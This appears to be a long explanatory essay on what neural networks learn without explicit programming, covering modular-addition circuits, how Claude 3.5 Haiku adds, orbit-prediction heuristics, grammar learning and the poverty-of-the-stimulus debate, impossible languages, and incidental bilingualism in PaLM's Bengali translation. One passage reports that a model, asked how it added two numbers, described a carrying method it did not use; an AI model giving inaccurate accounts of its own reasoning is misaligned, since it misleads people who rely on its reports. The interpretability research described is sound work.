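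The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it gives the method a weakness that the Clock does not have. Opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line, and nearly opposite numbers are almost as hard to add this way. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network's output, where the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation from each main circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Using several circles reduces the problem, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

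Which method a network learns follows from what each part of a transformer does easily. The Clock has to multiply values from the two numbers, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. When the researchers gradually increased attention from fixed to normal, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher setting.

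Even these two do not cover most of the cases. By the researchers' strict test, about 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the paper mostly does not explain. So the designers influenced the algorithm quite strongly through settings that they had no reason to think of as a choice of algorithm.

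*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites work from 2025 that treats the known addition algorithms as versions of a single scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The paper itself is about multiplication, where an earlier study had found no tidy set of frequencies. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The paper analyses a trained transformer in terms suited to these powers and finds a clock there too. This shows that a network's method can look disordered if the numbers are analysed in the wrong order.

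Circles also appear in networks other than text transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delayed generalisation and the same trigonometric identities in a *diffusion model*, the kind of network that generates images. Designers can also use these findings when they build a network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) returns to addition modulo 113 and builds in restrictions, such as making the network treat a + b and b + a alike, to stop it memorising and so avoid the delay. Designers who do this specify part of the algorithm as well as the function.

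### How a language model adds

The adding network was trained only on sums, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text that includes some sums. Its designers may never have set out to teach it arithmetic, so here they did not specify even the function. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59.

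The model uses two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One is approximate, and adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other is exact but handles only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. The last-digit route relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as people do, but nothing in it resembles carrying a 1 from one column to the next.

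When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method gives the correct sum, but it isn't the one the model used. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while learning to do arithmetic through a separate process. Asking a model for its algorithm is therefore a poor substitute for examining its internal computations.

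The model also uses the table of last digits in unexpected places. In one case, it was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). The part that handles 6 + 9 was active just before the model gave the year. When the researchers replaced it with the part for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The last digit became 8, as they had predicted, which is good evidence that the part does what they say it does.

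The account as a whole is less secure than the one for the small network. Lindsey and colleagues study a more readable but imperfect substitute for the model, and they satisfactorily explain only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Other groups describe the same skill in terms closer to the Clock. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* finds that a language model's addition circuit splits a sum into small modular sums and solves them in parallel on separate circles. For 6 + 8 it gets 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10, and the positions on the circles together identify the total. An article from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes MIT research in which language models store numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a corkscrew, and rotate it to add. A helix records roughly how big a number is as well as where it falls in a cycle, so these descriptions may be more compatible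 with Anthropic's two routes than they first seem.

### Good predictions without the law behind them

The result from modular addition may not generalise, because a network could learn to predict well without finding the rule that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of orbits and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not met in training were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

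Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had come to rely on something like this law, a little extra training should have enabled it to predict forces. The researchers trained it on some true forces, but its predictions were poor. They then took its predicted forces in five different samples of solar systems and used software to search for a formula that fit each sample. The software returned five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same software found Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

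Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that work for the task it was trained on and fail elsewhere. They found something similar with Othello, the board game Kenneth Li and colleagues had used when they recovered a network's internal picture of the board. The networks in Vafa's study chose legal moves about 90% of the time or better. But when the researchers trained them further on new questions about the board, the networks tended to treat two different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. One network trained to reconstruct the board often produced a board with some pieces wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves, which was all its original task required.

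This is consistent with Li's result, since a network can hold information about the board without relying on it when it learns something new. But it weakens the idea that such a network represents the game's rules the way a player does. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar point, citing a study claiming that what looks like a board inside the Othello network is really a large "bag of heuristics".

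The orbit network was accurate on new solar systems, so it had not just memorised its examples, but it generalised only to more of the same task. In the simulation the planets do not pull on one another, so each follows a fixed ellipse, and a network can extend an ellipse from earlier positions without calculating a force. Kepler predicted the positions of planets in much the same way before Newton was born. Modular addition offers fewer shortcuts of this kind, and weight decay penalises the obvious alternative, a large table of memorised answers.

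Designers can change what a network learns by building in more of the answer. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Pablo Lemos and colleagues, who built Newton's laws of *motion* into a network's architecture. That network did recover Newton's law of *gravitation* from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks to the plain transformer's inductive biases, rather than a shortage of data, to explain why it failed. The orbit network had already trained on 20 billion tokens.

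## Grammar learned from text

The orbit network predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly without relying on Newton's law. Language models predict words well enough to write fluent English, and they might be using rules of thumb in the same way. Linguists debated what a learner can get from examples long before these models existed. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences children hear are not enough to determine the rules of grammar, so children must be born with some knowledge of those rules.

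### Two rules that fit the same sentences

English speakers turn "The boy is ill" into a question by moving "is" to the front: "Is the boy ill?" At least two rules describe what they do:

- Move the first "is" in the sentence.
- Move the "is" of the main clause.

Both rules work for any simple sentence, but they give different results for "The boy who is smiling is ill", which has one "is" in the main clause and another in the relative clause "who is smiling". The first rule moves the first "is" and produces "Is the boy who smiling is ill?", which no English speaker says, while the second moves the main clause's "is" and produces "Is the boy who is smiling ill?" A speaker who follows the second rule has to treat "the boy who is smiling" as one unit, however long it gets, so linguists call it *structure-dependent*.

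Like the doubling program that had two examples and a formula with three numbers, a child who has heard only simple questions has data that allow more than one answer. Questions with a relative clause would show which answer is right, but *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such questions make up fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children. Adults also seldom tell children which sentences are ungrammatical.

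Children learn the right rule anyway. In an experiment Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama published in 1987, three- to five-year-olds had to ask such questions. The younger children got 38% right and the older ones 80%. None of the children simply moved the first "is", but they made other kinds of mistakes, such as saying "is" twice.

Chomsky inferred that children never seriously consider the first-"is" rule, because they are born knowing that grammatical rules depend on structure. He called this inborn knowledge Universal Grammar. His inference is known as the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*, and people who accept it are called *nativists*. *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) explains that, on the nativist view, grammar matures in a child much as an organ grows. The organ needs food, but the food does not determine its shape. In the paper's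 Dutch example, speakers shorten "dat is goed" ("that is good") to "das goed", but they never shorten "dat is" in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"), and no parent teaches them the difference.

Much of this argument is uncontroversial, including the claim that any learner that goes beyond its examples needs some inductive bias. The disputed step is the last one, that this bias must be specifically about grammar. *Usage-based* linguists, such as Michael Tomasello, think children need only general abilities, including spotting patterns and working out what other people mean. The crucial questions can also be a small share of sentences and still be numerous. Ten million words of the child-like text that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues collected contain about 1.4 million sentences, so even a rate of 0.1% would give a child about 1,400 of these questions.

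### The past-tense network

A neural network has no Universal Grammar unless somebody builds one in, so it is a natural test of the nativist argument. The first famous test covered a smaller part of grammar, the English past tense.

Children often say "came" at first, then say "comed" for a while, and later return to "came". Linguists had taken "comed" as good evidence that children learn a rule, since they can't have copied the word from adults. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a small network that went through the same stages without containing any rule about adding "-ed".

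The network received the sounds of a verb and had to produce the sounds of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland represented each word as a set of overlapping triples. For "came", these were the start of the word with *k* and *a*, then *k-a-m*, then *a* and *m* with the end of the word. They broke these triples down into features, and training adjusted the weights between the features of the verb and those of its past tense. They began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and the network learned all ten. They then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular. So many verbs taking "-ed" pushed the weights towards that ending, and the network began to make errors like "comed", from which it recovered with more training.

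Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long analysis of where this result came from. The errors appeared just when the researchers changed the training set from 20% regular verbs to about 80%. Pinker and Prince pointed out that children's vocabularies show no such jump when they start saying "comed". The researchers' training schedule had therefore determined when the errors appeared.

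The encoding also contributed a good deal to the network's results. It represented each word as a set of three-sound sequences, which suits a task where most of the change happens at the end of the word. But it caused problems. Different words can contain exactly the same sequences, and the network cannot tell such words apart. For some unfamiliar verbs its output was a jumble; for "mail" it produced something like "membled".

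This left open whether a network could learn the past tense. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported in 2018 that a more modern network, which took in words as sequences of sounds, avoided most of the 1986 network's problems. Pinker and Prince's lasting contribution was to ask how much of any learned grammar the experimenters put in through the encoding and the training schedule. They also noticed that the 1986 network could learn to reverse the sounds of every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave them unchanged, although no human language forms words by reversal.

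### Training on a child's share of words

Children hear an estimated 6 million to 60 million words by about the age of five, whereas today's large language models usually train on billions or more. The models' success is therefore little evidence about whether a child's experience is enough to learn grammar.

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes most of this advantage. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, from sources that include transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers of the first round reported that the winning systems scored better than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried arranging the text from easy to hard, roughly as adults simplify their speech for small children, but this mostly didn't help. The winners gained more from a better architecture, and their models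 could also go over the same text many times, which no child does.

BabyLM's tests cover grammar and comprehension broadly. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues concentrated on constructions that nativists use in their arguments, including the yes-no question. They trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what children encounter. About three-quarters of each of the three smaller sets was transcribed speech, while the largest was mostly written text. They also made versions of the three smaller sets without the telling examples, deleting every question with a relative clause in its subject and most sentences that would reveal how words like "herself" work. The deleted questions made up about 0.2% of the text.

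They then gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which had the lower *perplexity*. If the model gives a word probability p, the word's *surprisal* is −log₂ p, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal. A model with a perplexity of 8 predicts as well as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words at every step. Guessing would pick the grammatical sentence 50% of the time.

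| Grammatical sentence (and its ungrammatical partner) | Transformer, 10 million words, telling examples removed | Transformer, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will the man who did read the book leave?" ("Did the man who read the book will leave?") | 55.7% | 51.9% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |
| "The boy said the girl likes herself" ("… likes himself") and similar | 52.8% | 73.1% | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) |
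| "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" ("What did Ruth who helped like the girl?") | 37.4% | 65.4% | 55.3% (3 to 4) | 92.5% (4 to 5) |
| "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" ("Who did he trust Jack after seeing?") | 73.5% | 94.3% | 67% (3) | 78% (4) |

The children's figures come from older experiments in which children spoke or acted out sentences, so they show the direction of progress but can't be compared exactly with the models' figures. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all of these constructions from 10 million words, even without the telling examples, but that children learn most of them from fewer words.

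The evidence is weaker on Chomsky's own example. The transformer scored 55.7%, which is better than guessing, but a much cruder model, which only counts how often words follow each other in runs of up to five, scored 60.7% on the same questions after training on the same text. The transformer's score therefore can't show that it had learned a structure-dependent rule. More child-like text didn't help, since the score was about 54% at 50 million words and 52% at 100 million. An equally large sample of Wikipedia raised it only to about 60%.

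Training on far more text helped. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with the same architecture as the larger networks in the experiment, trained on 40 gigabytes of text and scored 78.7%. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, a recent model, directly which sentence was grammatical, and it scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on the three types of question. So a network can learn to tell these questions apart, but nobody has yet shown that one can do it from roughly what a child hears.

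### Orders of words the models had not read

Networks do better with some other patterns that their training text never displays directly. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". Many languages put the adjective and number after the noun, but they still tend to keep the adjective closest to the noun, then the number, then a word such as "these". In a survey of 576 languages, about 82% followed this pattern. People also extend it to made-up languages. When experimenters teach them phrases that each contain one such word and then ask for a phrase with two, most choose an order that fits the pattern.

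Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, ran a version of this experiment on transformers. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and rewrote every phrase with two or more of these words, so that "these two dogs" became "these dogs" or "two dogs". After training, they compared each phrase's probability in its usual order with its probability when the two words were swapped. The usual order was more probable in 76% of cases for their smallest model, 73% for the middle one and 70% for the largest.

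It is not clear where this preference came from. One theory is that people put the adjective next to the noun because particular adjectives go with particular nouns ("fluffy" with "dog"), while "two" goes with almost anything. The training text had the same pattern, but the strength of these associations predicted the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. The models may also have learned from phrases like "the two dogs", which stayed in the training text because the researchers did not count "the" when they removed phrases. A model that treated "these" like "the" would put it first. But that should help as much with "these fluffy dogs" as with "these two dogs", and the models were least consistent on pairs like "these fluffy", where people are usually most consistent.

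The experiment therefore gives usage-based linguists an example of a human-like preference in a learner with no built-in grammar, although the models probably did not acquire it the way people do. The experiment also covered only English, with 150 test phrases.

### Languages that people could not learn

Chomsky argues that a learner with no inborn grammar should learn languages impossible for humans as easily as human ones. This extends Pinker and Prince's complaint about reversed words to whole languages. Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in 2023 that models like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", and that studying them therefore reveals nothing about human language.

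In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues altered the BabyLM text to make a series of languages that nobody could plausibly speak. They trained new copies of GPT-2's smallest version on each language and compared their perplexity with that of models trained on ordinary English. Some of the altered text looks especially odd because GPT-2 can split a word into several tokens, as it splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

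| Change | "They clean his very messy bookshelf." becomes | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Hardest |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | Next hardest |
| Even and odd | They his messy he . clean very books lf | Somewhat harder than English |
| Full reversal | . lf he books messy very his clean They | Slightly harder than English |
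| Counting rule | They clean his very messy bookshelf P. | Very slightly harder than English |

In the last language, a marker (P for plural, S for singular) shows whether the verb is singular or plural, and it always comes four words after the verb. Linguists regard rules that count words as impossible in human languages. Kallini and colleagues compared this language with a version of English in which the marker immediately follows the verb. The models predicted the marker better when it came straight after the verb, but they learned the counting rule too. When the researchers copied the internal activity for a plural subject into a sentence with a singular one, the prediction switched to the plural marker in both languages. This means the models had found much the same mechanism for both, though they took longer to find it for the counting rule.

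This contradicts Chomsky's claim in its absolute form, since GPT-2 did not learn all the languages equally well. But the impossible languages it had serious trouble with were the scrambled ones. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that these are simply more complex or more random than English, and that a random shuffle leaves no word order to learn. Tim Hunter objected, also in 2025, that the experiment never compares a rule based on counting with one based on phrases. Putting a marker straight after the verb is easy under either kind of rule.

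Later experiments with other languages have had mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (*Anything Goes?*, 2025) used translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. In 11 of them, GPT-2 learned the real language better than every scrambled version of it. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But GPT-2 did not always learn a real language better than a scrambled version of a different one. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English with its tokens scrambled in groups of three, although children learn these languages without difficulty.

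Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found a weaker distinction, even when comparing each language only with altered versions of itself. They tried six changes to each of nine languages, and the real language was easier for GPT-2 on average in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, GPT-2 did at least as well with the order completely reversed as with the normal order. They concluded that the model lacks the biases that shape human languages. They also list differences from the earlier work that could have affected the result, including how they divided the text into tokens and how they adjusted the size of the training steps. If details like these can reverse the outcome, perplexity is an unreliable measure of whether a model is biased toward natural languages.

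Some of the disagreement also depends on which changes the researchers chose. One of Ziv and colleagues' changes only swaps the first and third words of each sentence, so a near-tie is hardly surprising. The severe scrambles, which separate words that usually help predict each other, have most consistently made learning harder. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards *information locality*, meaning it learns most easily when related words are close together. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) interprets the later studies similarly. Such a bias would explain why reversed sentences are so easy to learn, because reversal keeps every word the same distance from every other. Human languages also tend to keep related words close, but a model could have this bias without knowing that questions depend on the main clause.

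Larger models seem to be less sensitive still. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scrambling sentences by a fixed rule raised perplexity by 58% for GPT-2 and by 37% for a model with 3 billion weights. For the largest model tested, with 14 billion weights, the scramble raised perplexity by 17% and the counting rule by only 1.2%. This appears to support Chomsky, as Jia and colleagues say, but their larger models had already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary language before they were trained on the altered text. Those models could learn the scramble as a code for a language they had already learned, which is easier than learning an impossible language from nothing.

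### What is left of the nativist argument

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. His most persuasive argument is that a single counterexample disproves the nativist claim that no learner could acquire the grammar of a human language from examples without inborn grammatical knowledge. Nobody gave language models a Universal Grammar, yet they write complex sentences that are almost always grammatical. Piantadosi also thinks the models have an advantage as scientific theories, because they assign a definite probability to any sentence, whereas every linguist's grammar covers only part of a language.

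Roni Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla have replied, separately and together, that the models lack this knowledge or have only an approximation of it. Their best evidence comes from rare constructions. English speakers accept "the film that Mary praised and John hated" but not "the film that Mary praised and John hated it", because whatever is missing from the first half must also be missing from the second. In 2024 they reported that models handled common patterns of this type fairly well but failed on unusual ones such as this. They think the unusual ones show whether a learner has the underlying rule. The result may not hold for newer models.

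Katzir and Danny Fox raise another objection that better scores would not resolve. Speakers distinguish between whether a sentence is grammatical and whether it is likely. Chomsky's example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical although nobody would have any reason to say it. A language model's training objective measures only probability, so a grammatical sentence can score badly just because its words are unusual. Experimenters reduce this problem by comparing nearly identical sentences, but they cannot remove it. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer a related complaint, that a system trained on strings of words can only know about strings of words. They point out that children hear a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that children know only about sound.

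Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think that training a model on so much text is more like the evolution that produced the human brain than like a child learning to talk, so a trained model might end up with a counterpart of Universal Grammar instead of showing that nobody needs one. This is a fair point given the amount of data, but gradient descent, unlike evolution, does not depend on random mutation.

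Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They think that models learn real grammatical structure and that linguists should study how, but that models don't replace linguistic theory. Their view fits the evidence best. The strong nativist claim, that no general-purpose learner could ever master these constructions, looks wrong now that models choose the right yes-no question more than 96% of the time. The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that children bring something to the task that today's networks lack, because children need so much less text. That could be knowledge of grammar or something more general, such as an interest in what people are trying to say. Experiments on text alone can't show which it is.

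### What "without explicit programming" means for grammar

Nobody programs a language model with a rule for forming questions. Its designers could not supply a complete grammar of English even if they wanted to, because no linguist has managed to write one. The model therefore learns grammar that its designers did not program and could not fully spell out, though they can use it themselves. But Pinker and Prince's question still applies, because the designers of a modern model also make choices that affect which grammar it learns.

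One of these is the training objective. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions and found that they learned to move the first auxiliary verb, a mistake children avoid. Futrell and Mahowald cite 2025 work in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but trained networks to predict each next word, and these networks learned the structure-dependent rule. The sentences in that experiment were artificial, which may be why the effect was much clearer than in child-like text. Still, it shows that people can determine which of Chomsky's two rules a network learns by choosing the objective, without stating either rule.

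The way text is encoded also affects what a model learns easily. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned to count four tokens after a verb more easily than four words. GPT-2's designers chose an encoding that splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf", a division with no basis in any human language.

Some researchers go some way towards writing the grammar themselves by deliberately building in more structure. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained a transformer's attention to follow the grammatical structure of each sentence, which separate software had worked out. With 10 million words of training text, this transformer did better than their ordinary one on yes-no questions, but not on every construction they tested. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to prepare a network's weights before it reads any real language, and reports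 signs that this makes natural languages easier for the network to learn than impossible ones.

The text contributes the most. People who already knew English wrote or spoke nearly all of it, and their sentences followed rules that most of them could not have stated. A network can learn those rules only because word order preserves traces of them. When Jia and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in each sentence, making the models larger no longer helped. The gap between shuffled and normal English was 84% for GPT-2 and 92% for the model with 3 billion weights.

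## Translation without translation training, and the Bengali claim

Translation seems further than grammar from predicting the next word, but language models can translate. One Google system had trained on Bengali, but in 2023 an American television programme told its viewers that the system had taught itself the language without training on it. Researchers have since measured how much of a model's translation ability comes from text that its designers included by accident.

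### Why predicting the next word rewards translation

Some web pages contain the same text in two languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Airbnb listing for a Canadian flat. It begins "Magnifique et lumineux loft" and later repeats the description in English, starting "Beautiful, bright one bedroom Toronto loft".

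During training, a model has to predict the word after "Beautiful". Dozens of adjectives could describe a flat, so a model that ignores the French might give "bright" a probability of 1/64, which is a surprisal of 6 bits. If the model's weights connect "lumineux" with "bright", the probability might rise to 1/2, and the surprisal would fall to 1 bit. These probabilities are illustrative. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that make this connection, although translation is not part of the objective.

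To get a translation from the finished model, a user has to write a prompt that a translation would naturally continue. One way is to list several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then add a new English sentence and another equals sign. The most probable continuation is the French version of the last sentence.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's staff used this kind of prompt on GPT-2, which they had trained on millions of web pages after filtering out those not in English. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that GPT-2 could still translate a little French, which surprised the researchers because of the filtering. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text, or 0.025%. Some English pages also quoted French and explained it. In one, a speaker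 complains about the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum".

Researchers usually score translations with *BLEU*, which compares a system's output with a translation by a person:

BLEU = 100 × penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of words in the output that also appear in the person's version, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of two, three and four words. The penalty is 1 unless the output is too short. If the shares are 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is about 37. A good translation that uses different words from the person's version gets a low BLEU score, so even a professional translator would score well below 100. Scores from different test sets are not comparable.

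GPT-2 scored 11.5 translating from French to English and 5 from English to French. The second score is slightly lower than that of replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. The best system of the time trained without paired sentences scored 33.5 from French to English, but such systems typically had about 500 times as much French to learn from.

OpenAI did not filter non-English text out of the training data for GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, and about 7% of the words in it were not English. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports tests of GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt: a description of the task, a description with one example, and a description with several.

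| Model and prompt | English to French (BLEU) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, several examples | 5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 25.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, one example | 28.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-3, several examples | 32.6 | 39.2 |

On the leaderboard *Machine Translation on WMT2014 French-English*, GPT-3 scores 39.2, ahead of the 34.9 scored by MASS, a 2019 system designed to translate without paired sentences. GPT-3 translated better into English than out of it for most language pairs, as one would expect of a model trained mostly on English text. It scored more than 10 points below the earlier systems when translating into Romanian.

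GPT-3's translation scores rose fairly smoothly from the smallest version to the largest, rather than jumping at some size. Newer models follow a similar pattern. *Translation Heads* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 family on a single test set, with five examples in the prompt. Average scores rose from 12.15 for the model with 270 million weights to 24.55 with 1 billion and 37.51 with 12 billion.

Examples in the prompt raise the scores greatly, but they don't necessarily teach the model any French. In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021), researchers had GPT-3 translate some sentences without examples, then used those translations as the examples in a new prompt. Its French-to-English score rose from 25.49 to 31.75. Because the model had written the examples itself, they could not have contained any French it lacked, and they mostly showed it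 what kind of text to produce. The gain was larger for a smaller version of the model, whose English-to-French score rose from 2.84 to 14.32.

### What *60 Minutes* said about Bengali

CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google on 16 April 2023. In the transcript in Aldridge's *Google's CEO on AI*, the narrator says that one Google program "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice-president, then says that with very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". BuzzFeed News identifies the narrator as the correspondent Scott Pelley and the program as PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model that Google had announced in 2022. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?*, however, attributes Pelley's sentence to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief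 executive.

Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali in the training data. Press accounts variously put the amount at 0.026%, 0.006% or about 194 million tokens. BuzzFeed News attributes the 0.026% figure to the PaLM paper, and it matches the token count. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, about 5% of them computer code, which leaves about 741 billion tokens of ordinary language, and 194 million is 0.026% of that. The 0.006% figure is probably a mistake, because it would mean only about 44 million tokens.

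PaLM's training text contained more Bengali than it sounds like from the percentage. Bengali's share was almost the same as French's share of GPT-2's text, but GPT-2's 10 megabytes of French is less than 2 million words. PaLM's 194 million Bengali tokens would be nearly 39 million words, even at five tokens per word. That is within the range children hear by age five.

Pichai had made a narrower claim a year earlier, when he demonstrated PaLM at Google's 2022 developer conference. He said that the model had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate. After the broadcast, a Google spokesman, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said that Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate, and that it had learned such "emergent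 capabilities on its own".

Post was right that nobody had given PaLM a translation objective. But Pichai's statement about parallel sentences was about the data, so it can be checked by counting them.

The programme followed the Bengali story with Pichai's remark that people in the field call part of these systems a "black box". In the fuller quotation in AIwire (2023), he explains that they can't quite tell why a system gave a particular answer or got something wrong. This fairly describes how little anyone knew about PaLM's internal computations, but it is irrelevant to whether PaLM's training data included Bengali, which Google's staff could look up.

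### Counting the accidental translations

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, published a month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) counted cases of *incidental bilingualism*, their term for text in two languages that got into the training data unintentionally. Two of the researchers were at Google and one was at the University of Maryland. They examined English alongside 44 other languages.

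They split PaLM's training data into "instances", each a whole document or a piece of one up to 2,048 tokens long. Software labelled the language of every word, and an instance counted as bilingual if it had a long enough run of words in each of two languages. Within each bilingual instance, they converted every sentence into a list of numbers, with sentences of similar meaning getting similar lists, whatever their language. They then matched each sentence in one language with the closest in the other, and kept the pairs that were close enough and passed further checks.

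About 1.4% of the instances were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. The researchers found more than 30 million pairs, including 43,046 in Bengali and English. The count is probably too low, because the method missed translations of single words and phrases. Pichai's statement was therefore false, although he may well have believed it.

Most of the bilingual text was not translation. The researchers read 100 English-French instances and judged that 20 contained translations and another 20 had passages with related meanings, such as a summary. The rest included conversations that switched languages, French titles in English bibliographies, and unrelated text that shared a web page.

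The real translations were good enough to train an ordinary translation system. A system trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3, while one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection scored 38.1.

The training data even included the layout of a translation prompt. Researchers often ask a model to translate by writing "French:" before one sentence and "English:" before the next. Briakou and colleagues found 415 pairs labelled "French:" in this way, but only two labelled "Bengali:". PaLM could still follow the prompt in Bengali, so it had probably generalised the layout from other languages. This is better evidence for Google's view that the model combined abilities than a lack of translations in the data would have been.

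The linguist Emily Bender called Manyika's phrase "all of Bengali" an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim" and asked how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues measured PaLM's ability more precisely, using about a thousand sentences from Wikipedia. From Bengali to English, PaLM scored 30.8 with no examples in the prompt and 35.4 with five, compared with 44.9 and 47.2 from French. It was less reliable when translating from English to Bengali. With the usual prompt and no examples, only 66.5% of its translations were in Bengali, but the share rose to 99.5% when the researchers wrote each language's name in that language.

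### Taking the translations out

Counting pairs does not show that the model needed them, so Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM from scratch, removing more of the foreign text each time. They replaced it with other text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Training text | 1 billion weights, no examples | 1 billion weights, five examples | 8 billion weights, no examples | 8 billion weights, five examples |
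|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's usual mixture | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Without translated pairs | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | – | 17.3 | – |

The paper's five-example scores for the English-only models are identical to the scores in the row above, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.

Text containing translated pairs made up only 0.5% of the small models' training data, but removing it cut the 1-billion-weight model's translation score by more than half when the model was given no examples. The larger model's score fell much less. It may have been better at using weaker clues, such as words that look alike in two languages. Even the larger English-only model could translate from languages that use the Latin alphabet, partly because the language detector had let some foreign text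 into the training data.

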